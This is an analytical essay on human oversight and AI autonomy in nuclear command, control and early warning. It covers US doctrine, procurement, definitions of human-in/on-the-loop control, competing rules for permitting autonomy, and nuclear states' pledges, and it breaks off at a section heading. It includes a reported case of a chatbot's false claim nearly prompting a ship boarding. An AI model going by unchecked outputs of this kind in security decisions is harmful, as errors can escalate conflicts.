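# Human Oversight or Machine Autonomy in Nuclear-Relevant Military Systems, and Who Should Set the Pace of Technology

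## How a nuclear decision is made and what machines already do in it

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over these forces, which consists of managing them, planning their use, watching for attack, deciding whether to use them, and directing them after a decision. Computers have done some of this work since the Cold War, and armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks close to NC2 systems, and possibly inside them. Officers, diplomats and analysts disagree about how much of the work people should keep doing. Part of the dispute is about oversight, and whether a person should have to approve what a machine does in this work, or at least be able to stop it, unless somebody makes a good case for an exception. The rest is about pace, and whether people should decide how fast such machines arrive and what they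 are for, or armed forces should adopt whatever becomes possible.

Both questions depend on how nuclear decisions are made. The United States has published far more about this than the other nuclear states, so the public literature relies heavily on the American case, and other states' procedures may well differ.

### The five functions

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) explains that American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). (Shanahan is a retired lieutenant general and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.) NC2 is the President's authority and direction over nuclear operations. NC3 is the means through which the President exercises that authority: facilities, equipment such as radars, communications, procedures, and people such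 as watch officers. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many non-nuclear networks and sensors feed into them or could do so.

Doctrine divides NC2 into five functions, and a single land-based missile sitting in its silo has something to do with all of them.

- Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces. A maintenance team replaces an ageing part in the missile before the part fails.
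- Planning is the writing and revising of plans for using the weapons. Planners give the missile a target, and change it when the target moves or stops mattering.
- Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events. An officer judges whether a track on a radar screen is a missile heading for the silo.
- Decision-making is the assessment, review and consultation that precede any use. The President asks advisers whether to fire this missile, some other weapon, or nothing.
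- Force direction is the carrying out of the decision. A launch crew receives an order, checks that it is genuine and fires. Doctrine also puts termination, destruction and disablement under this heading, so an order to stop belongs here too.

### One warning, from sensor to launch crew

When a satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine over another country, software distinguishes the infrared signal from sunlight and ground fires and starts to estimate the object's path. If the object keeps coming, a ground radar may also detect it some minutes later. The radar matters because it works on a different physical principle, so a fault that causes a false alarm in one sensor will probably not cause one in the other.

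*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches while human operators interpret the information and assess the threat. The operators want to know whether the sensors are working properly and where the object is going. They also want to know whether an attack makes sense on that particular day, which the sensors cannot measure. If the operators and their superiors find the warning credible, they report it upward until it reaches the President, who confers with advisers and chooses among options that planners prepared long before.

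In every known case, the leader's order then passes down a human chain of command to the people who launch the weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that in no known arrangement does the leader press a button that ignites the engines.

People are involved at many points along the path, but they judge different things. The operators judge the evidence. The President decides how to respond, relying on a report that other people and machines have put together. The launch crew judges only whether the order is authentic and cannot check whether the attack is real. The number of people in the chain is therefore a poor guide to how many of them could catch a false alarm.

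How long this process can take depends on what the state is trying to save. Launch on warning means firing after sensors have detected an attack but before the incoming warheads land, so a state that acts on a false warning would start a nuclear war by mistake. A state would launch on warning to avoid losing the missiles under attack, most obviously those in silos, which cannot move and whose locations the enemy knows. Shanahan puts the time available for detection, assessment, consultation and transmission of the order at "mere minutes".

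Decisions are made very differently in a crisis that lasts days, such as a conventional war that one of two nuclear-armed states is losing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers this a much likelier road to nuclear use than an attack out of the blue. There may be no alarm. Leaders read intelligence reports, hear from allies, ask planners for new options and perhaps wait overnight before deciding. Shanahan allows days or even weeks for some decisions of this kind. A mistaken sensor reading matters less because there is time to check it. The leaders' picture of the enemy's intentions matters more, and it builds up slowly from hundreds of sources, many of which have no formal connection with nuclear forces. An error in one of those sources can reach the leader without anyone having thought of the source as an input to a nuclear decision.

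### Surviving an attack, and the two demands on a nuclear force

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its forces can survive a nuclear attack to retaliate. Deterrence between nuclear powers rests largely on this capability, because an enemy who cannot destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike has little to gain from trying. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists three parts of the American force: land-based intercontinental missiles, missiles on submarines, and bombers. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) is responsible for them. Submarines are the hardest of the three to find, and they can survive an attack that would destroy the land-based missiles in their silos. A leader who trusts the submarines to survive has less reason to launch on warning of an attack, although the vulnerable silos still create some pressure to do so.

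A machine can affect a nuclear decision without being connected to any nuclear weapon. Shanahan and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* both discuss AI that would help one state find another's submarines, and Shanahan also discusses finding mobile missile launchers. Such AI could operate entirely outside NC3, but the state whose submarines are no longer safe may doubt that it could retaliate, and the other side may be tempted to strike first. It therefore makes sense to call a system nuclear-relevant if it launches nuclear weapons, informs a decision about them, or threatens another state's nuclear forces.

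Every nuclear force also has to meet two demands, which specialists often call the always/never problem. Its weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and they must never detonate or launch without such an order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes both as tasks of the human chain of command, which has to get a properly authorised order to the launchers and prevent a launch without one.

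Measures that make a genuine launch order more likely to be carried out tend to raise the risk of acting on a false one, and vice versa. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an order travels over a single communications channel that works nine times in ten in wartime. A second, independent channel would cut the failure rate from one in ten to one in a hundred. But a false order could enter through either channel, so the second roughly doubles that very small risk. Requiring two officers to agree before a launch has the opposite effect. If each would independently act on a false order once in a thousand times, both would do so once in a million. But if each would fail to act on a genuine order once in a hundred times, the pair would fail to launch about twice in a hundred.

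All of this arithmetic assumes that failures are independent. Two channels that run through the same relay station are effectively one channel. Two officers who see the same wrong information on a screen will probably make the same mistake, and so will two warning systems that share software.

Warning sensors have a version of the problem too. If an operator sets a detector to react to fainter signals, it will miss fewer real launches but raise more false alarms. A better detector can reduce both errors, which is a large part of AI's appeal in early warning, but someone still has to choose how sensitive to make it.

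### AI in and around nuclear forces in late 2026

Most computers in nuclear forces run conventional programs, with rules that people wrote. In machine learning, the kind of AI now at issue, the system instead adjusts a vast number of internal numerical values until its outputs fit a body of example data, then applies those values to new inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* stresses that people generally cannot work out the resulting rules from these values. It also notes that machine learning is another way of programming a computer, so it could in principle be used wherever a nuclear force uses one. Nearly all the debate concerns uses between two extremes. One is auto-complete in a staff officer's word processor, which is uncontroversial. The other is the launch decision itself, which, according to the same article, no serious proposal would hand to a computer. The usual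 historical comparison is the Soviet Perimeter system, built to ensure retaliation if the leadership died.

US officials have confirmed that the command responsible for nuclear forces uses AI, but have said little about where. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told a congressional committee in a written posture statement in March 2026 that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). He said the purpose was to analyse and interpret "vast data streams". These could include missile-warning data, but they could just as well be maintenance records or intelligence reports, so the statement does not establish that AI has entered the warning path. A year earlier, his predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that the command planned to use AI to "enable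 and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority, but he also named no system.

Procurement documents are more specific, though they show what the Pentagon wants, not what it has. Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) is a call for bids, due by 24 September 2026, from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The office wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The software must display data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. It must give each alert a confidence score and show its reasoning and data sources. It must also work in three modes: with an analyst in the loop, who authorises the action; with a human on the loop, who watches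 and can step in; or automated, where the alert can trigger the next step by machine.

Whether this project counts as nuclear early warning is open to interpretation. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presented it as help for missile defenders, who must decide quickly where to use scarce and expensive interceptors. Agahi discusses it as a possible addition to nuclear early warning. Her inference is fair, since a picture of incoming missiles is useful to both missile defenders and early-warning staff, and it would be odd to withhold it from either.

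Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was also developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi explains that the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in command and control for Golden Dome, the missile-defence system that the United States is building. Golden Dome would shoot at missiles and would not launch nuclear weapons, but it is still nuclear-relevant to an enemy whose retaliation it might weaken.

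Outside analysts appear to disagree about how far nuclear states have gone in integrating AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal NC2 decision procedures, but he thought indirect integration, into adjacent systems, was "all but certain". In June 2026 Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written on AI and nuclear stability since 2024, told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. A month later Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, said that the United States and other major nuclear states were moving rapidly to integrate AI tools.

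These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Kimball was speaking of nuclear and conventional systems together, and Scharre and Depp agree that adoption is advancing on the conventional side, citing the use of AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the recent war with Iran. It is less clear whether Shanahan's finding still holds. Scharre and Depp say that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity is going forward, and software that guards NC3 networks is in some sense part of NC3. That software does not assess warnings or recommend responses, so Shanahan's finding can still hold if read narrowly. But the finding describes what was known about intentions in September 2025, so it does not prove that nuclear systems are free of AI a year later.

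Journalists have made stronger claims on weaker evidence. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from June 2026, uses government documents, contracting records and commanders' remarks to argue that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's missile launch or disable the missiles beforehand. This is a reporter's reconstruction, and no official has confirmed that it describes nuclear practice, though such a system would clearly be nuclear-relevant. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning, but a phrase from a programme's introduction is weak evidence about any particular system.

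One reported incident shows how the indirect route can work. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relays a CNN story based on four unnamed sources. During the Iran war, an American intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data on a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly indicated that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst put the claim into a formal report. Commanders believed it, and aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, traced the claim's source and called the operation off. The error arose in ordinary intelligence work outside NC3, with enough time for a second look, yet it could have produced a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

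There is even less evidence about China and Russia. Both have made declarations about human control, China in its own account of the November 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, and Russia in a May 2026 report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outsiders can learn about policy from such declarations, but very little about equipment. Shanahan remarks that the line between nuclear and other military systems is even more blurred in some nuclear-armed states than in the United States, which would make AI harder to spot there even for someone with good access. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* stated in 2025 that no specific use of AI for a specific NC2 purpose was publicly known for any country, and there seems to be no public evidence since then that would change this for China or Russia.

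## What oversight, autonomy and a default mean here

Most nuclear-armed states have endorsed some version of keeping a "human in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. But they share no definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This makes their declarations hard to compare, since two states could make the same promise and build very different systems.

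### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of detecting something, choosing a response and carrying it out. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, and a person watching can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody can stop it.

If a person does nothing, because she is confused or has lost communications, the action goes ahead when she is "on the loop" but not when she is "in the loop". This difference matters more for nuclear forces than for most others because communications may well fail in a nuclear war.

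A person on the loop also needs enough time to step in. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator supervising a gun that shoots at drones might stop it after one mistaken burst. With a nuclear missile, the first mistake would already cause unacceptable damage, so the operator would have to know what the system was about to do and stop it beforehand. That comes close to having a human in the loop, except that the system goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

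Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

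The Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it sets out how senior officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that "appropriate" was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. Even American officials misdescribe this policy. In 2021 a colonel working on defences against drones said it required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a defence official cited the directive when making much the same claim to reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

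The directive's wording may not last, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense that he worried a rapid revision could curtail human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon had already approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April. The revision describes a future move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about it, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This is consistent with the doctrine if the official meant only present systems, or if some of the actions that AI would initiate do not count as critical.

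### Four kinds of control

A promise of human control can mean at least four things:

- a person authorises the action beforehand;
- a person can stop the action once it has begun;
- a person understands the grounds for the action well enough to judge them;
- a person is answerable for the result.

Any of these can exist without the others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of a command chain that runs from raw sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, with no people in between. The leader authorises the launch, so there is a human in the loop. But everything she knows about the attack comes from the machine, and she has no independent way to judge whether it is right.

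In practice, being in the loop used to involve more than making the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) explains that people also checked and analysed what the command systems reported and dealt with technical faults. If AI took over the checking and analysis while people kept making the launch decision, the government could still correctly claim that a human was in the loop.

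Someone who can stop a system does not necessarily understand it either. An operator can have a working off switch without knowing when to use it. An engineer who reads the system's logs the next morning may fully understand what went wrong, but by then it is too late to intervene.

Answerability is the easiest of the four to promise. The official who spoke to NOTUS added that operators and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. This establishes whom to blame and may make the operator more careful, but it does not give her more information or time. Human oversight is the general term for arrangements that let people understand, authorise, correct or stop what a system does, so it requires more than assigning responsibility.

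### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out a fixed procedure without a person performing each step. Autonomy means that a machine selects and takes an action without a person approving it. A system can have either, both or neither.

If a President orders a launch and computers encrypt the order, route it and deliver it to the crews, that is automation without autonomy, because a person approved what the computers are doing. If an engineer wires a seismic sensor to a missile so that a nearby nuclear explosion fires it, the device is both automated and autonomous. Its procedure is fixed and simple, but nobody approves the launch when it happens.

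Neither word implies AI. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Conversely, a very advanced machine-learning model that only labels images for an analyst has autonomy only over the labels.

A weapon's autonomy depends on what it is allowed to do as well as what it can do. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company markets it with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to engage. The same hardware can therefore have a person in or on the loop, and an army could switch between the two by changing a procedure or a setting, which a foreign inspector might not detect by looking at the drone.

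*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command, Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and describes more automation in nuclear command as in effect "pre-delegating" authority to machines. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a computer that routes an order has no authority over whether to give it. But the description does fit automation that filters what people see. If software deletes a radar track before any officer looks at it, it replaces a judgement that an officer used to make.

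### A default and its three rivals

A default is the arrangement that holds unless somebody meets a stated burden of proof for departing from it. A usable default specifies the normal arrangement, who must make the case for an exception, how strong that case must be, and what happens if it fails. For nuclear-relevant systems, the proposed default is roughly that people approve the actions that matter and know enough to judge them. Anyone who wants a machine to act without approval must show someone else that a design with human approval cannot do the job adequately and that the autonomous design does not make a wrongful launch more likely. If they cannot show both, or if the evidence is unclear, human approval is still required.

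The American directive contains something similar for weapons in general. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three officials, two of them from the same posts, must approve them again before fielding. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon works under realistic conditions against an adversary trying to defeat it and that trained operators can switch its functions on and off. A weapon that fails the review does not go ahead, and a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

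This is a weaker rule than a default of human oversight, because the officials must check that the autonomous weapon is good enough but need not check that a version with human approval would have been inadequate. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which is presumably when people are most tempted to skip it. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to software that analyses warnings or drafts plans.

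The simplest alternative to a default is an absolute ban. Under a ban, no amount of evidence justifies autonomy, so nobody bears a burden of proof, and people can argue only about whether a particular system falls under the ban. That is an advantage when the stakes are high and the people asking for exceptions are persuasive. But a ban on autonomy throughout nuclear-relevant systems would also forbid many uses that few people object to, such as software that suppresses radar noise.

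Banning AI from NC3 would be an even broader rule. Chris McGuire, who suggested an early version of the American pledge while working at the White House, told ChinaTalk that people often misstate it as "no AI in NC3", which he considers "profoundly wrong". He expects AI throughout NC3 and wants to reserve for the President only the decision to use the weapons. Shanahan likewise reserves authorising and executing launches for people. An absolute rule for launches is compatible with a default, or any other rule, for everything else.

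Case-by-case weighing drops the presumption, so neither side has to prove anything first. Whoever decides compares the advantages and disadvantages of each use and picks the better option. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* offers six criteria for this comparison. A use of AI is less risky if mistakes would have minor consequences, businesses are already doing something similar, people have time to review the output, there is a clear truth to check it against, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and something independent can limit the damage when the AI fails. The criteria have no common unit, so the article suggests counting how many a proposal meets.

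This approach is sensible for a maintenance program. It suits a warning system less well, because the office that wants the software usually also has most of the information about it, and an analysis with no presumption will tend to favour whoever writes it. A burden of proof forces that office to produce its evidence. But if the burden falls only on the new system, as it does under a default, nobody has to show that the existing human procedure works, even though it might be terrible.

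A performance standard avoids that problem by treating people and machines alike. In its purest form, it accepts whichever arrangement gives the lowest risk of wrongful launch. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose a version with a fixed limit, for example a risk of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year. They borrow the idea from the regulation of civil nuclear power. The American regulator illustrates it with a skydiving rule that requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't specify a ripcord or an automatic device. Here the burden of proof falls on the state that operates the system, whatever mixture of people and machines it uses, and the state is supposed to meet that burden by calculating the risk.

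The calculation uses an event tree, which follows an initial failure through each safeguard that might catch it. Saltini and Pan give the example of an AI system that invents threat data. A second system may correct the error, or human operators may catch it by checking the original sensor data, or it may travel onward and become the basis for a strike recommendation. With invented numbers, suppose the false data appears once in ten years. The second system misses it one time in a hundred, the operators miss it one time in a hundred, and a leader who receives the false warning orders a launch one time in a hundred. The annual risk is

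$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-7},$$

which is 1 in 10,000,000, exactly at the limit. But an error good enough to fool the second system may also look convincing to the operators. If they miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000, fifty times the limit. Everything depends on a number for human behaviour under pressure that nobody has measured in a real attack.

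The historical record is too short to show that an accidental nuclear launch is extremely unlikely. If something has never happened in $n$ years, we can say with 95% confidence only that its annual probability is below about $3/n$. The nuclear-armed states have about 500 years of combined experience, with no known accidental launch. If all those years are comparable, the annual risk per state is below roughly 1 in 170 at that confidence level. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000,000 would take 30 million years of combined experience without an accidental launch.

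Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They concede that the technique handles human and organisational factors badly, and that regulators therefore keep some fixed requirements, such as layers of independent safeguards. They also think that even if quantification proves impossible, the attempt will have shown how little a promise of human control guarantees. That seems right, but a state would still have no rule for the systems it is buying in the meantime. Their limit also covers only half of the always/never problem. A missile that can never fire has no risk of accidental launch, so a state that wants a working deterrent would also need a limit on the chance that a valid order fails.

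The four rules can give different answers about the same machine. Suppose engineers are comparing two versions of a warning system. They estimate that the version in which a person approves each alert has a 1 in 1 million risk of a wrongful launch per year, and they are fairly sure the risk is between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 300,000. Their best estimate for the autonomous version is 1 in 2 million, but they have less experience with it, and the risk could be anywhere between 1 in 50 million and 1 in 50,000. A ban rules out the autonomous version whatever the estimates. Case-by-case weighing probably favors it, if nothing else counts against it, and so does the rule of choosing the lowest estimated risk. Saltini and Pan's example limit rules out both versions. A default keeps the person, because the autonomous version may be better but might also be far worse. If testing narrowed its range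 to between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 4 million, a proponent would have met this part of the burden, but would still have to show that requiring the person's approval meant giving up something important.

The default differs from a case-by-case judgement mainly when the evidence is poor, so the difference matters more if good evidence about nuclear systems is rare.

### What makes autonomy excessive

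Nearly everyone opposes "excessive" autonomy, but the word means nothing without a baseline. That baseline should depend on how far an action can contribute to nuclear use and whether anyone can undo it, not on the number of unapproved actions. A satellite can safely adjust its own orientation constantly without approval, whereas a single unapproved nuclear launch would be a catastrophe.

The fair baseline for a machine is the actual alternative, a tired officer with a few minutes and an imperfect display, rather than perfect human judgement. Zero risk is also a poor baseline for a military organisation, as the directive makes explicit. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and distinguishes this from never engaging any target.

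Whether autonomy is excessive depends on the rule. Under a ban, any autonomy is excessive. Under a performance standard, it is excessive once it pushes the risk over the limit, and under case-by-case weighing, once its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Under a default, autonomy is excessive if the best workable arrangement that still requires a person's approval would do the job adequately, or if nobody has shown that it would not. The second condition is demanding, since it can rule out a machine that is in fact safer than the people it would replace.

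### Five systems that act, advise or watch

The first test case is a filter that discards false radar returns. A person is in the loop only for the returns that the filter passes on, because she never learns that the others existed. There are far too many deletions for her to approve each one, so the filter's developers would have to justify an exception. They can collect plenty of radar returns from birds, satellites and weather to show that the filter removes clutter, but showing that it never removes a real attack is much harder. The Arms Control Association warned in 2024 that developers lack real data on nuclear operations and that an algorithm trained on simulations may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations. Under the default, it would be reasonable to require that the filter store the discarded returns where operators can inspect them, and that operators be able to turn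 it off.

Software that ranks strike options takes no action, so by definition it has no autonomy over a strike, and the leader who picks an option is in the loop. A default that covered only authorisation would allow it. But the leader may never see the options that the software ranked low or left out, and there is often no correct answer to check the ranking against. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* treats recommending courses of action as a worse use of AI than optimisation tasks, whose results people can measure. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders fits in the Pentagon's categories. The default should include understanding as well as authorisation. Planners would then have to show that people can see the assumptions behind the ranking and can produce options without the software, including "do nothing for now".

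An interceptor that fires by itself at incoming missiles is a clear example of a system with a human on the loop. It may have only seconds to shoot, and many missiles may arrive at once. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend crewed platforms or installations with personnel against such attacks, provided they shoot at objects, not people. In effect, the Pentagon has accepted one justification for the whole class. The default could accept it too, with limits on where the interceptor may fire and what it may target.

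The exemption is for "local defense", though, and a shield over a whole country probably would not qualify. Such a shield could weaken another state's deterrent, and an interceptor that hit a satellite by mistake might look like the start of an attack. Its proponents should therefore have to make a separate case, even if the shield uses the same technology as a system protecting a ship.

Russia's Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Outsiders do not know how autonomous it would be. If a Russian leader chooses the target and orders the launch, and the vehicle only navigates and avoids obstacles, then a person has authorised the nuclear use. The Pentagon's definition would make such a vehicle semi-autonomous, a category that includes "fire and forget" missiles. The same is true of an ordinary ballistic missile, which nobody can recall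 either. But a ballistic missile arrives in about half an hour, while a torpedo would probably take a day or more to cross an ocean. In that time the war could end, or the leader could learn that the warning behind the launch was false.

Under the default, a person would have to choose the target and authorise the attack, and the designers would have to justify having no way to recall the vehicle. It would be much harder to justify sending the vehicle on patrol with permission to decide for itself what or when to attack, since that would hand the nuclear decision to a machine. The Arms Control Association's 2024 paper proposes that autonomous weapons deactivate whenever they lose radio contact with their controllers. Radio penetrates seawater poorly, so this rule would probably make a vehicle like Poseidon unusable, which some people would see as an advantage.

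The fifth system searches for another state's missile submarines. It might consist of unarmed drones, sonar and software that selects where to search next. People could remain in the loop for every attack, and the directive would not apply to the drones because it excludes unarmed platforms. Yet the system is nuclear-relevant because it threatens forces the other state relies on for retaliation. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that AI-enabled conventional weapons can have a similar effect by threatening those forces' command network.

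Human oversight does very little to reduce this danger. The submarine would be just as exposed if an officer approved every turn each drone made. The default would still be useful in a crisis, when it could require a person's approval before a drone followed a missile submarine closely, since the other side might mistake this for preparation to attack, or the drone and submarine might collide. But the larger decision is whether to build the system, and a rule about who approves its actions cannot settle that. There may still be time to decide. The Arms Control Association judged in 2024 that several of the sensor technologies needed to make the oceans transparent were still immature, and that missile launchers on land could become vulnerable sooner than submarines.

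### A device that can only block a launch

The sixth case is a machine with a veto, which checks outgoing launch orders and can block them but cannot create them. Coded locks on nuclear weapons already work on this principle without AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* suggests using AI to control access to the weapons, for instance by recognising authorised people by the way they walk. It also mentions a way to disable an accidentally launched missile as an example of an independent safeguard.

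Such a device is autonomous by definition, since it refuses without asking anyone. A person remains in the loop for launching but not for the refusal. Under a strict default, the device would need the same full justification as any other autonomous system. Many people would find that perverse, because the usual worry is that a machine will start a nuclear war, and this one can only prevent a launch.

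An asymmetric default allows machines to prevent a launch but never to begin one. Every launch requires a human order, and the machine can block that order but cannot override a human refusal or launch when no order has been given. A lock that opens automatically when communications with the capital fail would break this rule if a launch could then follow without a human order, even if its designers described it as a safety device. The rule should also prevent machines from blocking orders to stop, since blocking a recall message would help an attack continue.

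The asymmetry exists because a wrongful launch is irreversible, while people can often repeat an order that a machine has wrongly refused. This is a good reason, but the veto can also block valid orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without the device the probability of a wrongful launch is 1 in 100,000 per year, and that the device stops nine in ten of them. It then prevents about 9 wrongful launches per million years. If the probability of a valid order is 1 in 1,000 per year and the device wrongly blocks one in a hundred, it also blocks 10 valid orders per million years. Even a fairly accurate veto can block more valid orders than wrongful ones if valid orders are much more common. Whether the veto is worth having depends on how much worse a wrongful launch is than a failure to launch when ordered, and people who rely on nuclear deterrence disagree about that.

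The numbers also don't account for an enemy who learns how to trigger the veto. Such an enemy could disable the whole force without firing a shot, and might therefore be more willing to attack. Using the device would require strong evidence about tampering and wartime failures, though less than for a machine that could launch.

One way to limit the harm from a mistaken veto is to let two or more officers override it after checking the order again. The mistake would then cause only a delay. In a crisis lasting days, the second check is worth that delay. But for a state that plans to launch on warning, a delay of a few minutes could have the same effect as a refusal. An override also weakens the protection, because officers who have all received the same false warning may override the one component that was right.

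Like the veto, the radar filter makes a launch less likely, because it can remove an alarm but cannot create one. An asymmetric default would therefore treat it leniently. But its failures are harder to notice than the veto's. An officer knows immediately that something has gone wrong when the veto blocks an order, but if the filter deletes a real missile, the officer sees an ordinary quiet screen.

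## What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons or of decisions about using them. Israel and North Korea have made no such promise publicly. None of the promises makes human control a default, because they leave open who would have to justify an exception and what would count as a justification. They also differ widely in how much of the path from sensor to launch crew they cover.

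### The decision alone, or the work around it too

The narrowest pledges cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The only one that two rivals made together came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, gave a similar assurance to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026. The Arms Control Association quotes him as promising human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", which could include decisions about where to deploy them, but Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, quotes him as saying only that humans would take the decision to use them. The second version is probably the better guide to Indian policy, because an Indian delegate had said nearly the same thing at the United Nations (UN) in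 November 2025, and News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that another did so in October 2026.

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a wider pledge in August 2022, in a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. France referred to this commitment in its report to the 2026 conference. Two months before the joint paper, the UK had also promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it used in its strategic systems.

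Suppose that during a conventional war, an AI system analyzes satellite images, intercepted messages and shipping records overnight. It writes a two-page assessment that the enemy will probably attack the country's missile submarines within twelve hours. The assessment goes straight to the head of government, who reads it and orders a limited nuclear strike. The order complies with the narrow pledge because a person made the decision, but it probably breaks the wide pledge because nobody helped produce or check the assessment that informed it.

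The narrow pledge also has a gap at the execution stage. A leader who switches on an automatic retaliation system before a war could claim to have made the decision then and treat everything afterwards as execution. The wide pledge covers execution, so it would still require a person to be involved when the weapons were launched.

But the wide pledge applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides which actions those are. It also doesn't set how much human involvement is enough. If an analyst had only skimmed an AI-generated assessment and forwarded it, the government could still say that a human was involved. A human was also involved when a chatbot's false claim about a Chinese cargo ship got into an American intelligence report. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a minimum standard under which leaders would have to know when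 AI had generated an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it. None of the seven states' pledges is this detailed.

### American wording, and the sentence that disappeared

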